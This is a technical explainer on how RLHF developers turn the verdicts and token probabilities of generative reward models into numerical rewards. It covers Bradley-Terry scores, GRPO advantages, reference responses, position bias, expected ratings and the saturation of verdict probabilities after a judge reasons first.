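# Turning the judgments of generative reward models into rewards for reinforcement learning from human feedback

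## What is a generative reward model, and why does training need a number from it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It suits tasks that no one can write a marking scheme for. For example, most people can pick the better of two drafts of an apology letter, even if few could define what makes one good. RLHF gets its training signal from such choices.

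*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example prompts and responses so that it follows instructions. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask annotators which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to these preferences. Finally, they train the language model itself, now called the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty on distance from the starting model keeps the policy from drifting too far as training raises its scores.

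The reward in that last stage usually comes once per response. In the token-by-token formulation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), every token gets zero reward except the final one, which gets a single number for the whole response. Human annotators supplied only choices, not such numbers.

### From choices to scores

The standard bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before language models. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

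$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If response $a$ has a score of 2.0 and response $b$ has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that people will choose $a$ about 82% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all preference pairs, where $y_+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_-$ the one the annotator rejected:

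$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator picks $a$ and 1.70 if the annotator picks $b$. Training therefore widens the gap between the two scores when they agree only weakly with the annotator, and changes them more strongly when they disagree.

Both formulas use only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. Scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 2.0 and 0.5. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the loss also allows the constant to differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 2.0 means very little by itself.

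The formula also gives meaning to the margin, or how much better one response is than another. A gap of 1.5 between scores corresponds to an 82% preference, and a gap of about 2.9 to a 95% preference. However, the training data often don't include margins. Lambert reports that when annotators give graded ratings, developers most commonly reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected", so the model has to infer margins from how consistently one kind of response beats another. Meta's Llama 2 team added the graded margin to the loss, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements.

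### Scalar reward models and judges

The most common way to produce the score $r$ is to attach a small linear layer to a language model, which maps the model's final internal state to one number. The result is a scalar reward model, which some papers call discriminative. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score without any text.

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output, which is text. Its prompt holds instructions for judging, the user's request and one or more responses, and it generates a judgment. "Judge" is the short name for it here. Any capable language model can do this on instruction alone, though developers often train one specially on preference pairs. In the simplest version of that training, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, set beside the Bradley-Terry loss, the judge learns to predict the annotator's label as its next token:

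$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the full prompt, including both responses, $l$ is the human label ("A" or "B"), and $\pi_\phi(w = l \mid s)$ is the judge's probability of giving that label as its verdict $w$. This loss has no term for the quality of a single response. The judge predicts the preference directly, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss fits a score to each response and derives the preference from the two scores.

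That describes a pairwise judge, which compares two responses in one prompt. A pointwise judge sees one response and rates it. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a typical pointwise prompt for its baselines, in which the judge receives criteria for a role-playing answer and returns an integer from 0 to 5. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a pairwise prompt of a kind common in training. The second response is a high-quality reference answer, and the judge decides whether the policy's response beats it. A listwise judge sees a whole set of responses at once. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, caution that a listwise score for one response can shift when the rest of the set changes.

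Either kind of judge can answer at once or reason first. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response A recommends six minutes and then cold water. Response B recommends somewhere between five and twelve minutes, depending on taste. A pairwise judge that reasons first might generate this (the example is invented):

> The user wants a soft yolk. Response A gives a single time and a way to stop the cooking. Response B gives a range whose upper end produces a hard yolk, so the user still has to guess. Response A is more useful. Verdict: **A**

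The final "A", in bold, is the verdict token, and everything before it is the reasoning trace. A judge without a trace would output only the verdict token. In both cases, the judge assigns a probability to each of "A" and "B" when it produces that token. These verdict probabilities could be used directly as a score, although after a trace like this one they tend to be very close to 0 or 1.

### Why use a judge at all

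A scalar reward model outputs a number directly. The main argument for using a generative judge instead is that it is more accurate, especially on material unlike the training data.

Mahan and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they trained on a dataset of general instructions, the scalar model and the best judges all picked the preferred response in about 73 to 74% of held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, their best reasoning judge reached 81.9% and the judge without reasoning 78.9%, both ahead of the scalar model. When they trained on mathematics, code and logic instead, the scalar models did slightly better on held-out pairs from the training dataset (about 94% against 90.2%), but on RewardBench's reasoning questions the Bradley-Terry model fell below chance while the reasoning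 judge scored 87.2%. The judges used more computation, since each of their scores is a majority vote over 32 samples, but voting added only 1.6 to 4.9 points in the team's own tests, too little to explain the gap on the reasoning questions.

Lambert's statement that judges tend to trail existing reward models on such evaluations looks dated. In the results that Song and colleagues collected, a 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge called J1 roughly ties with a strong 27-billion-parameter scalar model on RewardBench (93.6 against 93.8). J1 leads by 90.3 to 67.3 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects small changes in content and is not swayed by style. The two systems have different base models and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge format. Wang and colleagues come closer by training a scalar model and a judge from the same 3-billion-parameter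 model on the same preference data, though the judge was also given the annotators' written reasons. The judge ranked responses significantly better.

They then trained a policy with each, using the judge's verdict probability as its reward, and most of the judge's advantage disappeared. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed opponent, the policy trained with the judge scored 31.4% and the one trained with the scalar model scored 30.5%. The way the training algorithm uses a reward explains how a model that ranks answers better can produce a policy that is only slightly better.

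### What the algorithm does with the rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common algorithm for this stage. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network (the critic) to estimate how much reward to expect, and measures each response against that estimate. GRPO does without the critic. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores every one of them, and the algorithm measures each response against its own group:

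$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and it is the same for every token in the response. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The original experiments used 64 responses per question, while Wang and colleagues mostly used eight.

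Suppose four responses in a group have rewards of 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. The mean is 0.55, and subtracting it leaves 0.35, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. The average of their squares is 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The algorithm reinforces the first response strongly and the second slightly, and discourages the third slightly and the fourth strongly.

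Implementations differ slightly. *RankBuffer* (2026), a method for open-ended tasks, divides the sum of squares by $G-1$, whereas the calculation above divides by $G$. Using $G-1$ there would shrink the outer advantages from 1.4 to about 1.2 without changing their proportions. Most versions also add a tiny constant to the denominator because, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the standard deviation can be zero or nearly zero. When all the responses receive the same reward, the standard deviation and every advantage are zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt about which response was better.

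Near-ties are arguably worse. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so a difference of 0.02, which may well be noise, moves the policy as strongly at the extremes as a difference of 0.70 did above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, describes how dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages where rewards vary little, and mentions a 2025 proposal to drop the division. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard questions on which only a few responses succeed.

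### Order and margin

Wang and colleagues propose two requirements for rewards. A better response should receive a higher reward than a worse one to the same prompt, and the difference between the two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality.

The second requirement is only proportionality, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the reward's units. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of response $i$ and suppose the reward is $r_i = b\,q_i + d$ with $b > 0$. The mean reward is $b$ times the mean quality, plus $d$, so $d$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The standard deviation of the rewards is $b$ times that of the qualities, so $b$ cancels when GRPO divides by it. The advantages are therefore exactly those that the true qualities would have produced. The arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores also cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt, because GRPO only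 compares responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* similarly observes that group-relative advantages fit well with reward models trained on comparisons.

Stretching some gaps between rewards more than others has an effect that does not cancel out. The table shows four responses under three sets of rewards that all rank them in the same order.

| Response | Original reward | Advantage | Times 10, plus 3 | Advantage | Uneven stretch | Advantage |
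|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1.40 | 12 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.50 | −0.20 | 8 | −0.20 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | −1.40 | 5 | −1.40 | 0.02 | −1.73 |

In the last two columns, the best response loses nearly all its lead over the second and third. The algorithm now reinforces the third response almost as much as the best one, instead of discouraging it. Ranking the responses correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that training moves each one in the right direction, because the direction depends on whether a response scores above or below the group mean, and the mean depends on the margins between scores.

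A common factor cancels only if it multiplies the whole reward. Wang and colleagues multiplied their quality reward by factors from 0.05 to 10 and found that results were stable up to 0.5 and got worse above 1. They suggest that large factors amplify noise, but a common factor cancels in the formula. A likelier explanation, at least for the runs in which the policy reasons before answering, is that they add a separate reward of 0 or 1 for correct formatting. Multiplying the quality reward by ten leaves the formatting reward with very little weight in the sum.

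It is less clear how closely margins must match true quality in practice. No one can observe true quality to check the second requirement directly. *RankBuffer* spaces its rewards evenly by rank, which discards the original margins, yet its policy beat those trained on pointwise scores on all four of its benchmarks. The same model served as judge in training and in evaluation, which may inflate the result. Discarding margins may do less harm than using badly distorted ones, like those in the last two columns of the table.

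### The missing number

A pointwise judge returns a number for each response, as the algorithm requires, but those numbers don't always distinguish the responses. If it rates a group of eight with integers from 0 to 5, at least two responses must tie, and usually more will. *RankBuffer* reports that independently assigned scores often cluster in a narrow range, where GRPO either receives no signal or magnifies noise.

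Pairwise judges are more widely used than pointwise judges and capture finer differences, but their output is further from what GRPO takes as input. Suppose a judge has compared four responses in two pairs and found the first better than the second and the third better than the fourth. We can't tell from these verdicts whether the first is better than the third, or whether either win was narrow. Comparing every pair and counting wins would help, but a group of eight would require 28 judgments, where a pointwise judge makes eight. Even then, each verdict only compares two responses, while the formula for the advantage uses a separate number $r_i$ for each response.

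## How is a score read from the judge's token probabilities?

A judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.95 will usually output the same text as one that gives it 0.55. The probabilities preserve this difference, and a developer can compute a reward from them without further judging.

The common ways of reading a score from a judge's token probabilities date from 2023 and 2024. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained policies on the average of the judge's possible ratings, weighted by probability. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, scored solutions to maths problems by the probability of the word "Yes". Mahan and colleagues proposed a reward based on the probability that one response beats another. Developers still use these methods. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, call the probability of a preference label a "classic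 method" for producing reward scores. Wang and colleagues, in *RRC*, describe it as the typical way to use a judge in reinforcement learning, though they argue for replacing it.

### From logits to a probability

The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. If only the verdicts "A" and "B" count, with logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, the formula is

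$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

Suppose a judge compares a sampled response in slot A with another response in slot B, and its logits are 6.2 for "A" and 5.0 for "B". Exponentiating gives 492.7 and 148.4, so the probability of "A" is 492.7 / 641.1, or 0.77.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of scores. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan et al., 2025) uses the same identity to show that training a judge to predict the annotator's label minimises a Bradley-Terry loss on the two logits. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, each logit depends on both responses. The 6.2 in the example could change if response B changed, so it is not a score for response A alone.

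The calculation above leaves out the other tokens the judge could have output, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. If their exponentiated logits add up to 60, the softmax over the whole vocabulary gives "A" 0.70, "B" 0.21 and everything else 0.09. If the other tokens had 40% of the probability instead, "A" would fall to 0.46 even though the ratio of "A" to "B" stayed the same. Lee and colleagues avoid this by applying the softmax only to the verdict tokens, which in their prompts are "1" and "2".

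The score also depends on the temperature, a constant that divides all logits before the softmax exponentiates them. A temperature of 0.5 would double the gap in the example and raise 0.77 to 0.92. Changing the temperature leaves the order of responses unchanged but alters the margins between them, so developers need to hold it constant along with the rest of the scoring rule.

### The probability of beating a reference response

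With a pairwise judge, the usual solution is to choose one reference response for each prompt and compare every sampled response with it. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the reward for a response $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \pi_\phi(w = \text{A} \mid c, x, y, y_{\text{ref}})$$

where $c$ is the judging instruction, $y$ stands in slot A and the reference $y_{\text{ref}}$ stands in slot B. The reference is the policy's own greedy output, which is the text it produces when it always takes the most likely next token. A group of eight then needs eight judgments, and all eight rewards use the same yardstick.

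The response in the worked example gets a reward of 0.77. If the other three responses in a group of four get 0.62, 0.50 and 0.31, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. The advantages are then 1.3, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.4.

Mahan and colleagues arrive at a slightly different reward. Earlier RLHF work removed the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores by subtracting the score of a reference response, either one written by a human or one sampled from the model before reinforcement learning. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry formula shows that this difference in scores equals the log-odds of winning:

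$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = P(y \succ y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

A judge can supply $p$ directly, so it can provide this reward without scoring responses individually. The team proposed a judge that answers directly and one that reasons first, but did not train a policy with the reward.

Another option is to use $\log p$, the log-probability of the verdict. The table shows how the three rewards differ.

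| Probability of beating the reference | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

The log-probability spreads out responses that almost certainly lose and squeezes together those that probably win. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. Log-odds spread out both ends equally, but they can grow without limit, so a single response with a probability of 0.9999 gets a reward of 9.2 and may dominate its group. Plain probabilities can't exceed 1, which is one reason to accept the compression they cause.

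Whichever scale a developer picks, the score has to come from the same token every time. Suppose "A" means the policy's response won. If the code takes the log-probability of whatever verdict the judge gave, the policy gets as high a reward for a confident "B" as for a confident "A". The way a paper describes its reward also may not match the scale it uses. Wang, Gan and colleagues describe theirs as a log-probability, but their formula averages plain probabilities and produces scores from 0 to 1.

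### Weak and strong references

With plain probabilities, nearly all the sampled responses score close to 1 if the reference is much worse than they are, and close to 0 if it is much better. The next table shows this for four responses with evenly spaced hidden scores, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting GRPO advantages are in brackets.

| Response | Hidden score | Weak reference (score −5) | Similar reference (score 0.5) | Strong reference (score 6) |
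|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 (1.34) | 0.999 (0.91) | 0.82 (1.32) | 0.018 (1.64) |
| Second | 1 (0.45) | 0.998 (0.68) | 0.62 (0.51) | 0.007 (−0.05) |
| Third | 0 (−0.45) | 0.993 (0.05) | 0.38 (−0.51) | 0.002 (−0.68) |
| Fourth | −1 (−1.34) | 0.982 (−1.64) | 0.18 (−1.32) | 0.001 (−0.91) |

The similar reference gives almost the same advantages as the hidden scores. The weak reference mostly separates the worst response from the rest, and it gives the third response a slightly positive advantage although that response is below average. The strong reference mostly separates the best response from the rest and gives the second a slightly negative advantage.

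Noise in the judge's probabilities makes this worse. All four rewards against the weak reference lie within 0.02 of each other, so an error of 0.01 can put the third response ahead of the first. GRPO then trains on that error as strongly as on a real difference, as it does with other near-ties.

If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly, log-odds would avoid the distortion, because the reference's score would be constant across the group and would cancel. The advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for all three references. Real judges may not behave this way, because they read both texts together. If the reference omits a safety warning, the judge's preference may depend mostly on whether the sampled response includes one, and a different reference could shift the comparison to something else. Mahan and colleagues consider it a strength that judges don't assume a separate score for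 each response, but this also means that the choice of reference can change the ranking of the responses.

This is a good argument for using the policy's greedy output as the reference. It is usually close in quality to the policy's other samples, so most probabilities fall in the middle of the range, and it improves as the policy improves. A fixed reference takes less compute, because the developer can prepare it once, but it may be too strong at the start of training and too weak at the end. A reference that changes with the policy makes rewards from different stages of training incomparable. The policy may have improved even if its average reward is 0.5 in both the first week and the last. This affects monitoring more than the training itself, since advantages are relative to the group.

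### Position bias

A pairwise judge's verdict can also depend on which response comes first in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this position bias by asking three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to compare pairs of summaries, then swapping the two summaries and asking again. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those cases, the largest model usually chose the first position (94%), while the smaller two usually chose the second (91% and 99%). A correction for one judge's bias could therefore make another judge's bias worse.

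If every sampled response is in slot A, a bias of constant size does little harm because it raises or lowers the log-odds of the whole group equally, much as a weaker or stronger reference would. The bias is a problem when it is larger for some responses than for others, as in this invented example, which shows the probability that each response beats the reference.

| | Response in slot A | Response in slot B | Average |
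|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Second response | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A developer who used only slot A would reward the first response more, but that response's lead comes from the slot. Using both orders puts the second response ahead, and the first loses slightly to the reference.

Judging both orders and averaging is the standard treatment. Wang, Gan and colleagues build it into their reward:

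$$r(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\pi_\phi(w=\text{A} \mid c,x,y,y_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_\phi(w=\text{B} \mid c,x,y_{\text{ref}},y)\Big]$$

In the second term, the response is in slot B, so the formula uses the probability of "B". Judging each response in both slots doubles the number of judgments, to 16 for a group of eight.

Averaging the probabilities from the two response orders before choosing a verdict can be more accurate than combining a verdict from each order. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which reasoned first and then chose between "better", "equal" and "worse". Accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first, and 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two. The methods can only differ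 on pairs where the orders disagree. Combining verdicts turns a disagreement between "better" and "worse" into a tie, whereas averaging the probabilities keeps the stronger preference.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders doesn't recover the unbiased value, though. Suppose the true log-odds are 1, or a probability of 0.73, and being in slot A adds 2 to a response's log-odds. The two orders then give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. Averaging the log-odds (3 and −1) would recover the true value of 1 if the bias is a fixed addition.

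Judging each pair once, with the slots assigned at random, takes less compute. Over many prompts, the judge's preference for one slot then averages out. Within a single group, however, some responses land in the favoured slot and others don't, and GRPO treats the resulting difference in scores as a difference in quality. Random slots may therefore be worse for GRPO than putting every sampled response in slot A, where the constant part of the bias is the same for all of them. Random assignment is better suited to large evaluations and to the judge's training data, where it stops the judge from learning that one letter wins more often.

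### The probability of "Yes"

A pointwise judge has no reference response and no slots, so it avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues had their judge answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about one solution $y$ to a problem $x$, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score:

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Here $I$ is the question. They trained the judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by having it predict "Yes" or "No" as the next token. In the reasoning version, the judge first generates a trace $v$ that checks the solution step by step, and the score depends on that trace as well:

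$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

$I_{\text{CoT}}$ is the instruction "Let's verify step by step." The symbol $\sim$ means that the judge samples the trace at random, so the same solution can get a different score each time. The team therefore usually averaged the score over several traces.

In one of their examples, the trace helped the judge catch an error that a scalar model missed. In a maths problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, as if the two services cost $10 together. A scalar model scored this wrong solution 0.999. The reasoning judge worked out the correct price in its trace and answered "No", and its averaged score was 0.0015.

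The team designed this score for choosing the best of several candidate solutions. Only the order of the scores matters for that task, so a judge that always gives the right solution 0.9999 and the wrong ones 0.9990 makes no mistakes. GRPO also uses the size of the gaps between scores, so a score that works well for choosing the best candidate may not work well in training. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning in domains beyond the usual mathematics and code. Its reward is the confidence of a judge that checks responses against a reference answer.

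Open-ended tasks are harder for this method. A maths solution is either correct or not, but "Is this response good?" leaves the standard up to the judge. If the standard is low, a competent policy will get a "Yes" probability near 1 for almost everything it writes, as it would against a weak reference. A high standard pushes the scores towards 0. Developers can adjust the standard by rewording the question, but they can't easily make it rise as the policy improves, as a greedy reference does.

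### The expected rating

Asking for a rating instead of a yes or no gives the judge more room. Lee and colleagues prompted a judge to rate a summary from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect") and ended the prompt with "SCORE:", so that the next token would be the rating. They then used the probabilities of all ten ratings, not just the rating the judge would have output:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y)$$

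This is the expected rating, or the mean of the distribution. The team normalised the ten probabilities to sum to 1, then rescaled the expected rating to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, an expected rating of 7.3 becomes 0.4. Human annotators preferred summaries from a policy trained on this reward to those from the starting model 74% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length.

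On a scale from 1 to 10, some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" as the first token combines the probabilities of the worst and best ratings. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

The next table shows invented distributions for two responses on such a scale.

| Rating | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7 | 7.3 |
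| Second response | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 | 6.4 |

If the developer keeps only the most likely rating, both responses get a 7 and GRPO treats them as equal. Their expected ratings, however, differ by 0.9 because the judge puts much more probability on 8 and 9 for the first response and on 5 and 6 for the second.

Such ties are common. When Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges rate responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning, the most likely ratings tied in 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o as judge and in 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. Every pair in that benchmark has a labelled better response, and the expected rating identified it in about 70% of the tied pairs, which helps explain why the expected rating beat the most likely one in most of their tests. With ratings from 1 to 99, the most likely ratings still tied in 20% and 24% of pairs, respectively, perhaps because judges give a few numbers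 much more often than others. Rounding the expected rating to the nearest whole number on the same scale produced ties in only 3% and 7%.

The expected rating still reduces a whole distribution to one number. Another way to compare two distributions is the probability of superiority. Imagine drawing one rating at random from each distribution, many times over. Wang, Zhang and Choi define the measure as the share of draws in which the first response gets the higher rating, minus the share in which it gets the lower one:

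$$\text{PS}(X_1, X_2) = P(X_1 > X_2) - P(X_1 < X_2)$$

For the two responses in the table, the first rating is higher than the second in 61.5% of draws, lower in 13.5%, and equal in the remaining 25%. Subtracting 0.135 from 0.615 gives 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The probability of superiority measures how often one response outscores another but not by how much, so it can disagree with the expected rating. Suppose one response gets a 7 with probability 0.7 and a 1 with probability 0.3, perhaps because it contains a claim that may be badly wrong, while another always gets a 6. The first response has a lower expected rating, 5.2 compared with 6, but it wins 70% of the draws and loses 30%, so the probability of superiority favours it by 0.4. The expected rating seems the better choice if a bad failure matters more than a narrow win.

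Such cases seem to be rare in practice, or at least to balance out. On RewardBench, the expected rating and the probability of superiority were almost equally accurate (88.0% and 87.8% with GPT-4o, 79.3% and 78.9% with Llama-3.1-8B). A variant of the expected rating that subtracts a penalty for probability on ratings below the mean did slightly better than both (88.4% with GPT-4o, 79.9% with Llama-3.1-8B).

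The probability of superiority describes a pair of responses, so it doesn't give each response its own reward. A developer could compute one by averaging a response's probability of superiority over all the others in its group. This would need no extra judgments, because the eight rating distributions for a group of eight are enough to compare all 28 pairs.

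## Why do verdict probabilities collapse when the judge reasons first?

The expected rating and the probability of superiority are only useful if the judge spreads its probability over several verdicts. A judge that answers immediately often does this, but if it writes a reasoning trace first, it usually puts nearly all the probability on one verdict, even when the two responses are close in quality. This is called saturation or, in some papers, probability collapse.

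### The trace settles the verdict

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, including its own output. In the egg-boiling example, that text ended with "Response A is more useful. Verdict:", so a reader could fill in the next token without seeing either response. Text that argues for A and then announces B is rare, so the model gives "B" hardly any probability. The judge compared the responses while writing the trace and only repeats its conclusion in the verdict token.

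When the judge reasons first, the verdict probability measures how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, rather than how close the comparison was. Suppose a judge compares two almost equally good cover letters and writes, "Both are strong, but A has a slightly better opening, so A is better." It then compares a good cover letter with a page of insults and writes, "A is clearly better." The probability of "A" could be above 0.99 both times. If the reasoning instead ends without a clear conclusion, as in "A is more detailed, though B is easier to read," the probability might be 0.7, however large the real difference is.

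*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a failed attempt to get around this. Its judges could choose among four verdicts, including "CONFLICTING", but too rarely chose the ones that favour neither side. The researchers checked the verdict token's probabilities to see whether "CONFLICTING" had been a serious contender when a judge picked something else. But the output format put a reasoning field before the verdict field, and they concluded that the token only transcribed a decision the judge had already made in prose. A near-zero probability for "CONFLICTING" therefore didn't show that the judge had never considered it.

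Another of their attempts suggests that reasoning isn't the only cause of extreme probabilities, so removing the trace doesn't guarantee a useful spread. When they told the judge to answer with a single letter, the three letters it didn't choose still had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one in ten billion each. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of a continuing sentence.

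Extreme probabilities are harmful unless the judge is nearly always right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared verdict probabilities with how often response A won, using 490 pairs. Among the pairs where the judge gave "A" a probability below 0.2, the average probability was 0.03, but A won 31% of the time. The paper attributes this gap to token probabilities reflecting the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer.

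### One reading and the average over traces

A judge that samples its traces can reach different verdicts on the same pair. Its overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the traces it might write, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(\text{A} \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\, P(\text{A} \mid s, z)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt with both responses and $z$ is a trace. A developer who runs the judge once and reads the verdict token gets $P(\text{A} \mid s, z)$ for a single trace, not the average on the left.

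Suppose 70% of traces end in favour of A, with a verdict probability of 0.99 for "A", and 30% end in favour of B, with a probability of 0.01 for "A". The overall probability is

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

or about 0.70. But no single run ever produces 0.70. Each reading is either 0.99 or 0.01.

The variance of the verdict shows how much of the judge's uncertainty a single reading misses. An outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which here is 0.696 × 0.304, or about 0.212. This is the exact sum of two parts: the uncertainty left once a trace is finished, which is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.010, and the disagreement between traces, which is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.98², or about 0.202. About 95% of the judge's uncertainty therefore comes from which trace it happens to write, and the verdict token's probability reflects only the other 5%.

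If the judge samples its trace at random, its readings are correct on average (0.696 over many runs) but very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Suppose one response beats the reference in 70% of traces and another in 60%. With one independent reading each, the better response scores higher 28% of the time, the worse response scores higher 18% of the time, and they tie 54% of the time.

If the judge decodes greedily, it writes the same trace every time, which removes the noise. But if that trace favours A, the probability it gives A is always 0.99, and repeating the judgment never reveals the 30% of sampled traces that favour B.

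Saturation doesn't always hide disagreement between traces. If every trace favours A because A's opening is slightly better, the overall probability is also 0.99, and sampling more traces won't lower it. Whether 0.99 is too high depends on what the probability should match, such as the share of annotators who prefer A.

The probability of "A" before any reasoning can differ from its average over reasoning traces, because reasoning can change the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that judges opened with one letter and then reasoned their way to the other in 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge.

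### Clamped labels in *Constitutional AI*

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic noticed saturation early, when they trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). A judge saw two responses and one of 16 written principles, and chose the less harmful response. The team collected 182,831 such comparisons, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a scalar reward model on both. The judge's probabilities were therefore training labels for the reward model, which supplied the rewards.

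When the judge answered directly, the team used its normalised probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as soft labels, which gave much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. The team suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. On test questions with known answers, the judge's probability for an option roughly matched how often that option was correct.

The team also asked the judge to "think step-by-step" before giving its verdict. Reasoning made large models noticeably more accurate on the test questions, but the traces usually stated which option was better, so the resulting labels were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Policies trained with these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped the labels, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60%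 helped more, so they used 40–60% for their main results.

Such severe clamping might help because of how the Bradley-Terry loss uses soft labels. With a soft label $t$ for response $a$, the loss on one pair is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$.

| Label for the preferred response | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
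| 0.60 | 0.41 |

A label of 0.99 pushes the scores about eleven times as far apart as a label of 0.60. If the judge is that confident about nearly every pair, the reward model learns large gaps even between similar responses. Large gaps also help the reward outweigh the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may be why the unclamped policies became extreme.

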